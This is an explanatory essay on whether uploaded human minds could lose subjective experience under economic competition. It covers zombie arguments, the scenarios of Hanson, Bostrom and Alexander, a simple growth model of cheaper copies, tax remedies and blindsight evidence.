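# Uploaded minds that run without subjective experience, and whether they could be told apart from philosophical zombies

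## Uploads, subjective experience and zombies

Mind uploading is the proposed copying of a human brain into software. The resulting program, called an *upload* or emulation, would reproduce the workings of a particular person's brain closely enough to behave as that person would. The economist Robin Hanson, who wrote a book about a society of such programs, calls them "ems". Nobody has made an upload, but philosophers and futurists discuss them, partly because an owner could copy one like any other file and put the copies to work.

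One worry in this literature is that competition could favour digital workers with little or no subjective experience, a future that the philosopher Nick Bostrom and others have described. Whether such workers could exist, and whether anyone could identify them, depends on how much of a brain an upload copies and on what "experience" and "zombie" mean. In these discussions, "zombie" covers at least three different creatures.

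### From brain to program

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) divides brain emulation into three stages. First, researchers record the activity of a living brain, using electrodes or microscopes that detect fluorescent markers in active cells. After death, they fix the brain chemically, cut it into slices often tens of nanometres thick, image the slices and trace the neurons through the stack to produce a *connectome*, a map of which neurons connect to which. Finally, they build a computer model from the map, tune it until its activity matches the recordings, and connect it to a real or virtual body. *Mind Uploading* (Chalmers, 2014) calls the slicing route destructive uploading and notes that many people expect it to come first. It also describes gradual uploading, in which tiny devices learn the behaviour of one neuron after another and take over from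 each, and nondestructive uploading, which would need a brain scanner far finer than any in prospect.

A program can imitate a person without being an upload. Zanichelli and colleagues call a model a *simulation* if it matches a brain's outputs by any means, and an *emulation* only if it produces them through the same internal causes, at some chosen level of detail. Their example of a simulation is a language model trained on somebody's diary. It may write convincingly in the diarist's style, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will probably invent one. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that it has none.

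In late 2026 even the emulation of small animals is incomplete. Researchers have about ten complete wiring maps of the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, but their models reproduce only basic behaviours, and recordings reach roughly half of its neurons at once. Work on the fruit fly has moved fastest. On 3 September 2026, Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* presented a complete map of a male fly's brain and central nervous system, made with the Janelia Research Campus and the largest brain map to date. It covers about 166,700 neurons (Popular AI, 2026, *Fruit fly brain AI is real*) and over 300 million connections (The New Indian Express, *Scientists map 300 million connections in fruit fly brain*). Hobbyists soon had the virtual fly "playing" video games, which led the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault to look at the code. Mineault (2026) concluded in *Are flies playing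 Beat Saber?* that "we have not uploaded flies", since most of the demonstrations he could check did not run the full loop from sensing to movement. The startup Eon Systems had claimed a full fly emulation in a virtual body in March, but according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* it had not released the part that joins brain to body. Emulating a mouse, with some 70 million neurons, is much further away. The largest dense map that Zanichelli and colleagues list covers a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, with about 120,000 neurons, and Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, from January 2026, reports mouse models only for single regions, such as a 50,000-neuron column of the visual cortex.

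Computing power alone is not enough to copy a brain faithfully. In 2024 a team at Fudan University simulated 86 billion neurons, the number in a human brain, on 14,000 graphics processors, at 1/120th of natural speed and for about five minutes of brain time. But the team had to guess the wiring from an MRI scan about a million times too coarse to show single cells, so the result resembles a human brain mostly in its size. Even a perfect connectome, Mineault explains, would give the number of connections between two neurons but not the exact strength or delay of each, nor the electrical properties of the cells. Mandelbaum (2022), in *Everything and More*, adds that serotonin, dopamine and many other substances, which a connectome also omits, change how neurons respond, and that in the worm they act on every neuron and every synapse. A drug can calm or excite a person within minutes, probably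 without changing the wiring. Nobody knows what level of detail a faithful copy would need.

### What "experience" means here

A person who smells coffee detects certain molecules, names the smell and perhaps walks to the kitchen. There is also "something it is like" for that person to smell it, a phrase that became standard after Thomas Nagel's 1974 essay about bats. This felt side is *subjective experience*, which philosophers also call phenomenal consciousness. It includes the experience of pains, colours and moods. It is distinct from intelligence, wakefulness and having a concept of oneself, although in people these usually occur together.

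In the 1990s the philosopher Ned Block distinguished subjective experience from what he called *access consciousness*. Information is access-conscious when a system can freely use it to reason, speak and guide its actions. For example, a driver who notices a red light, can mention it and brakes for it has access to the fact that the light is red. Because the definition concerns only how information is used, an engineer could in principle check whether a machine meets it by tracing where the information goes. An upload working as an accountant would need access to its figures to do its job, but the definition leaves open whether it would experience anything as it added them up.

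Block thinks that even ordinary people experience more than they can access for use in thought and speech, and much of his case rests on an experiment that Mandelbaum describes. Subjects briefly see three rows of four letters. If a cue picks out one row after the letters have vanished, they can report three or four letters from it, whichever row it is. Without a cue, they can report only three or four letters from the whole array. Block takes this to mean that the subjects experienced all twelve letters but could access only a few of them, so that experience "overflows" access. Other philosophers reply that the subjects may have experienced a grid of vaguely letter-like shapes, and that the details of a row became part of their experience only when the cue drew attention to it. The experiment does not decide between these readings, because the evidence for both is the subjects' reports and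 a report requires access, and anyone questioning an upload would face the same difficulty.

Chalmers gives another reason to distinguish experience from everything a system does. He argues that complete knowledge of a system's physical structure might be enough to establish how it behaves and whether it is alive or intelligent, but would still seem to leave open what it is like to be that system, or whether it is like anything. He cites Frank Jackson's story of Mary, a neuroscientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room. She knows all the physical processes associated with colour vision but not what it is like to see red. Chalmers also notes that no one has a "consciousness meter" that would settle the matter directly.

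By itself, this shows only a gap in people's knowledge. Experience might be entirely physical, even if people are badly placed to recognise that it is. Concluding that it is not entirely physical requires a further argument, and the best-known one uses zombies.

### Three kinds of zombie

A *philosophical zombie*, or p-zombie, is an imagined being physically identical to a conscious person but without subjective experience. If a woman and her p-zombie twin each bite into a lemon, the same neurons fire in the same order in both. They pull the same face and say "that's sour", but the twin doesn't experience the sour taste or anything else.

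Hardly anyone believes that such twins exist. The thought experiment is about whether they are possible, in a sense of "possible" loose enough to include worlds with different laws of nature. Chalmers, who made p-zombies famous in the 1990s, uses them in what philosophers call the conceivability argument:

1. One can conceive, without contradiction, of a world physically identical to this one in which nobody has subjective experience.
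2. Whatever one can conceive without contradiction, even after ideal reflection, is possible.
3. If such a world is possible, the physical facts do not by themselves fix the facts about experience.

If p-zombies are possible, experience is something over and above the physical facts, and something besides the arrangement of matter has to account for it. Tables, by contrast, need only the right arrangement of matter. Nobody can coherently describe a world that matches this one atom for atom but has no tables, because once the atoms are in place, so are the tables.

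Some critics of the argument, most prominently Daniel Dennett, deny that anyone really conceives of a p-zombie. In their view, people imagine a body that behaves normally but lacks some vague inner glow, without imagining everything the brain is doing. If they did imagine all of it, they would find nothing left to remove. Other critics grant that p-zombies are conceivable but deny that this makes them possible. Before modern chemistry, people could conceive of water that was not H2O, yet water is H2O and could not have been anything else. Defenders answer that those people were conceiving of some other clear, drinkable liquid, which is possible. They add that pain cannot be explained the same way, because anything that feels like pain is pain. Philosophers have not settled this dispute. Defenders also have difficulty explaining what experience contributes to anyone's talk about it, since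 a p-zombie insists that it is conscious from exactly the same physical causes as its conscious twin.

An upload runs on chips, so it cannot be physically identical to the person it copies, and discussions of uploads need other notions of a zombie. A *computational zombie*, or c-zombie, performs the same computation as a conscious person on different physical parts, without subjective experience. Suppose technicians emulate the woman with the lemon, neuron by neuron, and give the emulation a virtual lemon. Its signals match hers at every step and produce the same grimace and words. If the emulation has no subjective experience, it is a c-zombie.

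A *behavioural zombie* acts like a conscious person but works differently inside and has no subjective experience. The diary-trained language model described above would be an example if it were improved enough to pass for the diarist in any conversation, and if it experienced nothing. Its different inner workings would not by themselves show that it lacked experience.

Simulated animals already show that lifelike behaviour can come from a mechanism very unlike the animal's own. In *The digital sphinx*, Tuthill and colleagues (2026) connected the wiring map of a worm to a virtual fly body and trained an artificial network to translate the worm's motor signals into leg movements. The result walked very much like a fly, but it was biologically meaningless, as the researchers intended, because worms have no legs and the trained network could compensate for whatever the worm's wiring lacked.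 An observer who saw only the walking could easily have taken it for a good model of a fly.

### Whether an upload would have experience

*Functionalists* hold that a state is a pain or a taste because of its causal role in a system, whatever the system is made of. On this view, a good enough upload has experience, and c-zombies cannot exist. Chalmers sides with the functionalists on uploads. His basic reason is that nobody understands how either silicon or neurons could give rise to experience, and he knows of no principled difference between them that would favour neurons. He supports this with a thought experiment in which artificial parts replace a brain's neurons one at a time. He also answers the common objection that a simulated rainstorm makes nothing wet. Wetness depends on what a thing is made of, he argues, but some properties depend only on how it is organised, which is why a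 simulated computer is a computer. If experience also depends only on organisation, uploading preserves it. All this assumes that a computer can reproduce what the brain's parts do, which Chalmers grants for the sake of argument.

Many writers on digital minds take a similar position. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) state that sufficiently high-fidelity emulations of human brains would be conscious, though they offer their propositions tentatively and refer to Chalmers and others for the arguments. Mandelbaum counts global workspace theory, which holds that a state becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely, among the theories favorable to this conclusion.

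*Biological theorists*, of whom Block is the main example, hold that experience depends on the specific machinery of living brains, perhaps on the way neurons pass information back and forth between electrical and chemical form. A computer that carries out the same steps would lack that machinery and therefore lack experience. Block argues from overflow, the claim that people experience more than they can access. If they do, experience cannot simply be availability to reasoning and speech. He also argues from the fact that no one has explained how a brain state could be an experience, but Mandelbaum doubts that this helps, since the biological theory does not explain it either.

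Facts about brain chemistry count heavily against uploads built from a wiring map alone, but they support the biological theorist less than they seem to. A functionalist can reply that the copy should then include the chemistry, and the perfect upload that Chalmers imagines does duplicate the relevant parts below the level of the neuron. Mandelbaum accepts that this reply is open but points out that uploading may then require far more data than its advocates hoped. The two camps would disagree about a copy that included everything relevant to function, and there is very little evidence about such a copy. In *Replication Ethics*, the physicist Kent (2019) argues that even if software could capture all of human behaviour, it would not follow that the software is conscious unless functionalism is true, and that science has no firm facts about consciousness to settle whether it is.

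*Dualists* accept the conceivability argument's conclusion that experience is something beyond the physical facts, but this does not settle whether uploads would have it. If experience belongs to a soul that acts on the brain, a scan would miss the soul, and the copy might not even behave like the original, since one of the causes of the original's behaviour would be absent. Chalmers, a different kind of dualist, thinks that laws of nature tie experience to how a physical system is organised rather than to what it is made of. He can therefore hold that p-zombies are possible in principle, but that a faithful upload would be conscious under the actual laws of nature. A biological theorist who is also a physicalist denies that p-zombies are possible, but expects every upload on an ordinary computer to lack experience, however exactly it copies the brain's computation.

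## How a society of uploads could come to run mostly without experience

A society of uploads would lack experience from the start if the biological theorists are right. If the functionalists are right, the first uploads would be conscious and would lose experience only if something later removed it. Experts on digital minds mostly seem to expect conscious uploads. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) reports a survey of 67 people with relevant expertise, whose median estimates were a 90% chance that a computer system could in principle have subjective experience and a 50% chance that one would exist by 2050. Respondents thought brain simulations were the most likely kind of system to have subjective experience. These estimates don't cover whether conscious software would stay conscious under economic pressure.

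Competition is the most commonly proposed reason that uploads might lose subjective experience. Writers have developed this scenario in parts since the 1990s, and no single text sets out all of it. Hanson contributed the first part, the economics.

### Cheap copies and low wages

In a 1994 article in the magazine Extropy, Hanson assumes engineers will be able to copy a brain before they can write an equally capable program from scratch. He compares this to moving old software to a new machine, which a programmer can do without understanding how the software works, as long as they understand the language. Each copy of the resulting upload is a skilled worker who needs hardware but no training.

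Hanson considers an upload who is a contract lawyer. Someone offers to pay for a copy of her. She would keep her job, her spouse and her paintings, while the copy would start with nothing. She might well agree if the copy could earn enough for a life worth living. If lawyers' wages were far above that level, the copy could even borrow the money for its hardware and repay it from its earnings. The same reasoning applies to each further copy, so the copying continues until wages fall to the lowest level any lawyer will accept. This would happen even if most lawyers refused to copy themselves, because copies of the few who agreed would fill the profession. A large share of all contract lawyers would then be copies of one person.

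How far wages fall depends on how little uploads will accept. Few people today would work for a subsistence wage. But copying preserves a person's values almost perfectly, so the minority who value life even when it is hard would soon make up most of the population. Hanson expects investors to speed this up by lending to those people. Wages would then approach the cost of keeping an upload running, which is mostly computer rent, since an upload has no body to feed.

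Hanson expects selection to favour whatever gives a family of copies the best long-run financial return. Uploads would therefore not become as poor as possible, because some leisure and training would pay for themselves. He expects "frills" to disappear, meaning consumption that adds too little to productivity, but he doesn't count experience among them. He mentions experience only to say that some people will doubt whether an upload feels anything, and that many others will believe it does because it acts as if it does.

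The uploads in this economy might be fairly comfortable. In the comments on *Superintelligence 18*, an online reading group's discussion of a later book by Bostrom, Hanson points out that low-paid uploads need not be hungry, cold or ill, and that their surroundings could look luxurious by present standards. Another commenter agrees only as long as the luxury doesn't distract anyone from work, since competition would otherwise remove the uploads who cared about it. By the same reasoning, if experience slowed work down or used up hardware, competition would remove the uploads that had it.

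### Minds rented out in parts

Hanson expected the upload era to end once people understood brains well enough to modify them substantially, perhaps by merging copies or splitting off parts of minds. *The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) starts from roughly that point with a scenario called "The Mindless Outsourcers". Neuroscientists learn to isolate the parts of an uploaded mind that do particular jobs, such as arithmetic or language, and connect them to parts of other people's minds. Modules that follow a common standard can work with more partners and earn more, so standards spread. An upload that needs its accounts done can then rent time on a better arithmetic module from a specialist firm, so it has little reason to keep its own. Later it hires a language module to put its thoughts into words, and an "executive" module to scan its goals and manage its affairs. Uploads that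 insist on doing everything themselves may enjoy it, like people who knit their own cardigans, but more efficient uploads gradually outcompete them.

Bostrom grants that whole minds might survive, but he sees no compelling reason to be confident that they would. They might survive if a mathematics module worked well only with a language module tailored to it, and both only with a matching executive module, because the most efficient unit would then have roughly the abilities of a human being. But human minds may have their present form only because biological brains cannot copy a module at will or send large amounts of data directly to one another, and neither limit would apply to uploads.

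The paper uses comparisons to consider whether whatever replaced human minds would have experience. Companies and states are complex and contain conscious people, but few people think that a company itself feels pain, or that a neurosurgeon harms the diseased piece of brain she removes. A future society might contain only single modules, which would be like the piece of brain, and vast colonies of modules, which would be like companies. Bostrom calls this "an uninhabited society". It could be richer and more sophisticated than any today, but it would contain nobody whose welfare mattered. He does not object to minds running on silicon, and a world of conscious machines would not be uninhabited in his sense. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* gave this future its best-known description, a Disneyland without children.

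Companies are an imperfect comparison because their employees exchange information slowly, by talking and writing, whereas Bostrom's modules would exchange it as quickly as the parts of a single brain do. On global workspace theory, a colony might well have experience of its own if every module received the important results of the others. Outsourcing could then leave the world with fewer and stranger conscious minds, rather than none. The scenario is more convincing about motives, because experience could disappear without anyone wanting it to, through a series of sensible purchases by each upload.

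The loss could also come in one step, which would be easier to prevent. If experience depended on a single component and engineers knew which one, customers could ask whether a worker had it, and a law could require it. If nobody knew, the loss might go unnoticed. Uploading itself would be such a step if experience depended on biology, as some theorists hold. People might upload willingly, one after another, because everyone who had uploaded before them reported being well and happy. Uploads would also have few biological rivals in the long run, since copying an upload takes moments and raising a child takes decades.

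Outsourcing is closer to the opposite extreme. An upload could replace a thousand modules one at a time, with each replacement removing a thousandth of what matters and making the upload slightly richer. It would be hard to say which replacement it should have refused. If it asks itself after the four-hundredth whether it still feels the same, the module that composes the answer may already have been replaced.

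A 1967 experiment shows how thoroughly selection can remove traits that are no longer useful. *Technology will destroy human nature* (2012) retells it alongside Bostrom's scenario. The biologist Sol Spiegelman put viral RNA in a dish with the raw materials for making more of it, moved some of the copies to a fresh dish, and repeated this many times. The RNA no longer had to produce a protein coat or do anything else except multiply, and shorter strands multiplied faster. After 74 generations it had shrunk from 4,500 bases to 220. The essay predicts something similar for human traits as technology removes the constraints that made them useful. But the viral RNA could lose the instructions for its coat and still multiply. The upload scenario assumes that uploads could likewise lose experience and still do useful work, and the experiment provides no evidence for that.

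### Minds tuned for work

Separating a mind into modules would take a good understanding of the brain, but Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, thinks much cruder methods could have a similar result. His *Book Review* (2016) discusses Hanson's *The Age of Em*, which suggests that people would learn to make small "tweaks" to uploads long before they could design a mind. Many of these would be equivalent to psychiatric drugs. A software drug could act on one small region of the brain, and it could not cause bodily side effects because an upload has no body. Researchers could also test it on thousands of identical copies and restore any that went wrong from a backup.

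Two tweaks worry Alexander most. One is a permanent dose of a simulated stimulant, adjusted so that the worker's mind cannot drift. If an upload drafting contracts began to wonder about philosophy, its employer would raise the dose. The other gives the employer control of the worker's reward centre, the part of the brain that makes some activities feel worth repeating. A worker with both tweaks might never think, or want to think, about anything except the task at hand. Alexander doesn't expect public disgust to prevent this, because employers could ignore the 99% of people who objected and copy the 1% who did not.

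He places such workers near the end of a range from present-day people to what he calls the Ascended Economy, an idea he takes from the philosopher Nick Land. He illustrates it with a company that makes batteries for electric cars. It replaces its workers with robots, its inventor with an algorithm that designs batteries, and its chief executive with a program that runs businesses. Banks run by algorithms replace the shareholders, who wanted yachts. The batteries used to go into a car that took a child to football, but now they go into lorries that carry raw materials to other such companies. Each change is profitable, and by the end the economy grows without serving anyone.

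Alexander writes that he is "not even sure what it would mean for the ems to be conscious" in such a world, because they would be doing nothing interesting with their consciousness. That reason concerns the value of their experience. Someone on a strong stimulant who thinks of nothing but a contract is still conscious of it. Tuning of this kind therefore leads most directly to the other scenario in Bostrom's 2004 paper, called "All-Work-And-No-Fun", in which the workers may stay conscious but spend their lives on drudgery.

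Uploads would lose experience itself only if the modifications continued. *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?*, an excerpt from Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), describes how this might happen. At first, the owners of capital would choose whatever feelings made uploads most productive. These might be joyful eagerness or an anxious fixation on avoiding mistakes, and Bostrom says nobody knows which. In the long run, explicit calculations of how good each outcome is could replace pleasure and pain in motivating workers. After enough changes, the uploads might differ so much from their original human form that they were no longer conscious.

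Bostrom thinks this danger is clearest for artificial intelligence, which need not resemble a human mind at any stage. AI could also make the upload economy unnecessary. Alexander doubted in 2016 that uploads would come first, because engineers have usually built things without copying biology. The first aeroplane, for example, did not flap its wings. His doubt looks better founded in late 2026, when AI systems do a good deal of paid work and nobody has fully emulated a fly. But the argument from competition applies to any worker that an owner can copy and modify, whether uploads or AI come first.

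### How quickly a small saving could spread

A commenter on *Alexander on Age of Em*, Hanson's reply to the review, imagines an upload that does the same work as others with 10% less processing power, and sees no reason why a company would not switch to it. Suppose that this upload saves the 10% by doing without experience. A simple model shows how fast its copies could spread. It rests on these assumptions:

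- A conscious copy costs 1 unit to run for one round, and a copy without experience costs 0.9.
- Both types work equally well and earn the same wage.
- Every copy spends all its earnings on running copies of its own type in the next round.
- No copy changes type, and no government interferes.

For each unit it earns, a conscious copy can pay for one copy in the next round, while a copy without experience can pay for 1/0.9, or about 1.11. The ratio of copies without experience to conscious copies therefore grows by a factor of about 1.11 every round, whatever the wage is.

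Suppose one copy in a million lacks experience at the start. The two types are equally common after *n* rounds, where (1/0.9)ⁿ = 1,000,000, so *n* = ln(1,000,000) / ln(1/0.9) = 13.816 / 0.10536, or about 131 rounds.

Few people would notice anything for much of that time, because the copies without experience take about 87 rounds to reach 1% of the population. They then take only 44 more to reach half, and another 44 to reach 99%.

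The length of a round could vary widely. Bostrom's 2004 paper suggests that a population of uploads might double in days or less, while Hanson's book, in passages that Alexander quotes, describes an economy that might double every year, month, week or day. The table uses a one-month round as an illustration and shows how the result depends on the size of the saving.

| Saving from leaving out experience | Rounds from one in a million to half | Time if a round takes a month |
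|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20 | under 2 years |
| 10% | 131 | 11 years |
| 5% | 269 | 22 years |
| 1% | 1,375 | 115 years |
| 0.1% | 13,800 | 1,150 years |

The 5% row roughly matches the comment's suggestion that the researchers who developed the cheaper upload might charge 5% of its wages as a licence fee, which would take about half of the saving. The fee would slow the upload's spread, but it would also give other researchers a strong reason to look for the next improvement.

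The model can also illustrate Bostrom's two meanings of "outcompeted". If each copy earns 1 unit a round, conscious copies can exactly replace themselves, so a million stay a million while their share of a growing population shrinks towards zero. But Hanson's argument implies that the wage would fall below 1 once workers who needed only 0.9 were common. At a wage of 0.9, the conscious copies can afford to run only 90% of their number in each new round. Their number halves every six or seven rounds, and a million fall to a single copy after 131.

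Bostrom considers even the milder outcome a disaster, because matter and energy that could have supported worthwhile lives would go to other uses. Real conscious uploads would have more protection than those in the model, because some would have savings or property that strict enforcement of property rights could let them keep. Those rights would not help them much with resources that nobody yet owned, since the more efficient type would probably reach those first.

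### Whether experience would be a cost at all

All these results depend on the figure of 0.9, and nobody knows whether the real figure is below 1. If experience made workers 10% cheaper for the same output, then by the same calculation the copies without experience would disappear.

Hanson's reply to Alexander gives reasons to expect something like that, at least for a while. Workers who take breaks get more done, and this doesn't seem to depend much on their motivation. Mind-wandering distracts people from the task at hand, but it also helps them find hidden problems and opportunities. People who attend only to their immediate tasks often lose out to colleagues who build relationships, which love and sex can help form. More generally, the parts of the human mind exist because they helped people's ancestors compete, so an employer would do better to repair and reuse them than to discard most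 of them. Hanson's example is Alexander himself, who writes long, careful essays despite a demanding job as a psychiatrist. Hanson doubts that drugs to make him forget sex and daydream less would improve his output.

This is a good answer to the claim that employers would want workers incapable of a stray thought. It answers the worry about experience less clearly. A copy without experience might still take breaks, daydream and make friends, as in Hanson's examples, if the processing behind those activities can run without experience. Hanson also limits his claim to the early period his book describes and offers no long-term assurances. That caution seems right, because an argument from the needs of human ancestors loses force as uploads become less like humans.

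Experience might also survive as a form of display. A peacock's tail doesn't help it find food, but it reliably signals fitness to peahens because only a fit peacock can grow and carry one. People dance, write poems and throw parties partly for similar reasons. If future minds had to show off their quality, play and perhaps even consciousness might still be useful. Bostrom cannot rule this out, but he doubts it for several reasons. Many displays in nature serve to attract mates, and uploads would reproduce by copying. An upload that wanted to prove its abilities could let an auditor inspect it, much as a borrower today shows a bank statement rather than an expensive watch. And some extravagant displays have little value in themselves. He gives the example of the potlatch ceremonies of the Kwakiutl people of the American Northwest, in which rival chiefs publicly destroyed great quantities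 of their own wealth.

Experience would make a particularly poor signal in any case because, unlike a peacock's tail, it isn't visible. An employer could see only what an upload did, and a copy without experience that behaved the same way would perform equally well.

A more hopeful possibility is that experience comes with intelligence and cannot be removed from it. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who according to Forethought's *consciousness and competition* works on the character of Anthropic's Claude models, raised this in a July 2025 talk called *Can goodness compete?* He compares consciousness to time off. A demanding firm gives its staff only as much time off as keeps them productive, and it might treat consciousness the same way and look for workers who didn't need any. But he notes that nobody yet understands consciousness well enough to say how fragile it is. Perhaps any agent that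 can model itself and the world and examine its own states has some. If so, even the harshest competition would leave a world full of experience, because it would still reward intelligence. Carlsmith leaves that question open, and is less hopeful that pleasure would survive.

### Conscious owners and unconscious workers

Carlsmith also separates three things that the model above combines: the labour, the values that direct it, and what those values are about. When parents hire a guard to watch over their children, the guard does the work, the parents' concern directs it, and the children are what matters. An economy could likewise employ workers without subjective experience on behalf of conscious owners, who would spend the proceeds on conscious lives. Bostrom also allows that robots without feelings might reduce conscious beings' share of wealth but increase total wealth enough to leave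 conscious beings better off.

A society that ran "mostly without experience" in this sense might be very good. People don't object to tractors feeling nothing, and it would be better to give dull or unpleasant work to software that felt nothing than to software that suffered. The danger comes from workers that feel nothing but also own property, keep their earnings and decide what to do with them, as the copies in the model do.

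Conscious owners would still have to compete with one another and with any owners who were not conscious. Suppose one owner reinvests everything her workers earn, while another spends a tenth of what hers earn on art, holidays and conscious company. If their investments earn the same return, the second owner's wealth relative to the first's is multiplied by 0.9 every round. This is the same factor as before, so conscious lives could dwindle even if all the workers cost the same.

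The second owner could remedy this by reinvesting everything now and enjoying the results later. Carlsmith calls the idea that this always works the strategy-stealing assumption, a term from the AI researcher Paul Christiano. Under this assumption, agents with good values are at no inherent disadvantage, because they can copy whatever their rivals do to gain resources and differ only in how they finally use them.

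Carlsmith suspects that the assumption is false in important cases. He imagines agents he calls "locusts", which want only to grow and consume as fast as possible. Locusts might burn up a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1% sooner. Anyone who wanted to use the galaxy for something else could not copy this strategy without destroying what they were competing for. They also could not agree with the locusts to slow down, as two countries in an arms race might, because the locusts would not see the burning as a waste.

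How much this matters depends on unknowns such as whether a region of space is easier to defend than to attack. One commenter on the talk guesses, without a model, that there is perhaps an 80% chance that defence is easier, and infers that ignoring the locusts would lose about 20% of the future's value. Carlsmith thinks the best futures would probably require considerable limits on competition, at least where locusts are concerned, but he also finds the power needed to impose such limits frightening.

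### Taxing the saving away

Bostrom's 2004 paper considers what such limits might look like. He calls agents that keep consciousness and worthwhile interests "eudaemonic", from the Greek word for flourishing. He doubts that anyone could prevent non-eudaemonic agents from arising, since learning and new combinations of modules might produce them unexpectedly and some people would choose that path deliberately. A ban on outsourcing would be expensive because it would rule out the best way to do many jobs. He prefers to tax outsourcing and subsidise eudaemonic minds. Firms would then outsource only where the gain was large, and the tax and subsidy rates could be high enough for conscious minds to flourish.

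In the model, a copy without experience costs 0.9 to run and a conscious copy costs 1, so the tax on copies without experience would have to be 11.1% of their running costs to make the two types equally expensive. A subsidy of 10% on the running costs of conscious copies would have the same effect. Small errors in the rate would do little harm. With a tax of exactly 11%, copies without experience would keep an advantage of 0.1% and would take about 13,800 rounds to become half of the population (last row of the table).

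Bostrom gives three reasons to doubt that people who value conscious lives could sustain them by paying for them privately, without government involvement. Powerful agents without experience might steal from conscious ones or influence legislation in their own favour. The values of conscious agents might drift over many generations of copying. Finally, the survival of conscious life is a public good, so even if millions of people wanted it, each could reason that a single contribution makes no difference and leave the expense to others.

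One country acting alone could not solve the problem either. If it taxed its most efficient workers, countries that didn't would grow faster, and selection would operate between countries instead of between uploads. Bostrom concludes that only a *singleton*, his term for a world order with a single decision-making power at the top, could control the process. It could be a democratic world government, a stable alliance, or even a moral code so widely shared that it enforced itself. He acknowledges that creating one might increase the risk of permanent global oppression. *Technology will destroy human nature* predicts that any such attempt will fail.

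There are some reasons to be less alarmed. An authority might not need to catch every offender, just as the police don't need to prevent every theft to keep property reasonably safe. In the model, an authority that waited until untaxed copies made up 1% of the population would still have 44 rounds before they made up half. Agreements are also easier to keep when keeping them is cheap. Governments phased out CFCs, which damaged the ozone layer, and an agreement to preserve experience might also succeed if experience added only 0.1% to the cost of a worker. At 10%, the temptation to cheat would be much greater, and Hanson warned in Extropy that people might use cryptography to hide forbidden uploads.

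Any such policy also depends on being able to tell the two types apart. Hanson's article suggested taxing uploads and their copies and giving the money to people whose wages had fallen. A tax office could collect this tax without knowing which uploads were conscious. But if every upload were taxed at the same rate, both running costs would rise in proportion, so their ratio would stay at 0.9 and conscious copies would disappear as fast as before. Bostrom imagines auditors who check an upload's abilities, and they could check for experience too, but only if they knew what to look for.

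Even a good test might not be enough. Suppose inspectors can recognise 99% of the copies without experience, and those copies pay the full tax. The remaining 1% have a design that passes the test, so they pay no tax and keep their whole advantage. Every copy they make inherits the design. They start as one in a hundred million of the population instead of one in a million. By the same calculation as before, they make up half of the population after about 175 rounds, so the test delays the outcome by only 44 rounds.

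## What people do without experience, and what it saves

The model above assumes that an upload without experience can do the same work as its rivals, and that leaving out experience makes it cheaper. Nobody can test either assumption on an upload, but human behavior provides some evidence. People drive home while thinking about something else, and some patients with brain damage respond correctly to objects they say they cannot see. Writers who describe minds running on autopilot are usually thinking of cases like these.

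The evidence that these people lacked experience comes mostly from their own reports. Someone who reports no experience may have had none, or the experience may have been too faint to seem worth mentioning. The person may also have paid no attention to it, as people usually pay none to the pressure of a chair against their back, or forgotten it within seconds. Their reports show that people can do skilled work without experience only if the experience was really absent.

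### Blindsight

Most signals from the eyes reach the cortex through the primary visual cortex, at the back of the head. People who lose this region on one side of the brain go blind in the opposite half of their visual field. Some can still respond to things in the blind half, an ability the psychologist Larry Weiskrantz named *blindsight*. *Visual perception from the perspective of a representational, non-reductionistic, level-dependent account* describes how Weiskrantz and his colleagues asked a patient, DB, to guess where a light had flashed. When DB guessed by moving his eyes, he did only slightly better than chance. When he pointed with a finger, his guesses closely matched the light's position, especially when the light was large. He could also tell an X from an O, though he insisted that he saw neither.

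GY, the most studied patient, lost nearly all of the primary visual cortex in his left hemisphere in a traffic accident when he was eight. As a boy he walked into lamp-posts on his right, but in the laboratory he can name the direction of a moving spot on that side with close to 100% accuracy in some conditions.

Another patient, TN, did something more like everyday work. Two strokes, 36 days apart, destroyed his visual cortex on both sides when he was 52. *Intact navigation skills after bilateral loss of striate cortex* (2008), by Beatrice de Gelder and colleagues, describes how he walked down a long corridor where they had placed obstacles. He hit none of the boxes, chairs and other objects in his way, according to Scientific American's *Blind man "sees," cruising through obstacle course without a hitch*. Yet *Looming sensitive cortical regions without V1 input* describes a test in which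 researchers showed him small white circles at 64 positions on a screen, and he reported none of them. In daily life, however, he uses a stick and needs another person to guide him, according to *Neural correlates of body and face perception following bilateral destruction*.

Most researchers think blindsight is vision without experience. In *Blindsight Is Qualitatively Degraded Conscious Vision* (2021), the philosopher Ian Phillips argues that it is very poor conscious vision, which patients are too cautious to report. He relies on signal detection theory, a mathematical account of how people decide whether a faint signal is present.

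Suppose that a person's brain activity varies around 0 when they are shown a blank screen and around 2 when they are shown a dim light, measured in standard deviations. The distance between the two averages, written d′, measures sensitivity. To answer "Did you see anything?", the person also needs a *criterion*, a level of activity above which they say yes. They will say yes to 84% of the lights if the criterion is 1, but to only 3% if it is 3.9.

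Now the experimenter shows a blank screen and a light, one after the other, and asks which contained the light. The person only has to choose whichever produced more activity, so the criterion no longer matters. The share of correct answers is Φ(d′/√2), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. For a d′ of 2, this is about 92%. A cautious person would therefore deny seeing almost every light and still choose correctly that often, much as blindsight patients do.

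Phillips thinks patients are cautious partly because their experience is so unlike ordinary sight. The wording of the question does seem to matter. When researchers asked GY whether he was "aware" of a spot, rather than whether he had "seen" it, his blind area almost disappeared. Overgaard, Fehl and colleagues (2008), in *Seeing without Seeing?*, found something similar in a patient called GR. She showed typical blindsight in two experiments, but a third, in which she rated the clarity of her experience on a graded scale, suggested that her vision was conscious but badly degraded.

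Michel and Lau reply in *Is Blindsight Possible Under Signal Detection Theory?* that GY may well be aware of fast, high-contrast movement, but caution cannot explain his answers about dim or still patterns. They point to an experiment in which researchers weakened the images on his good side until he scored equally well on both sides. He reported awareness on 43% of trials on the good side and 3% on the blind side. He was just as willing to bet money on his blind-side answers, so he was not simply timid about them. He knew he was doing well overall, but his bets matched his correct answers less closely on that side, so he was worse at telling which ones were right.

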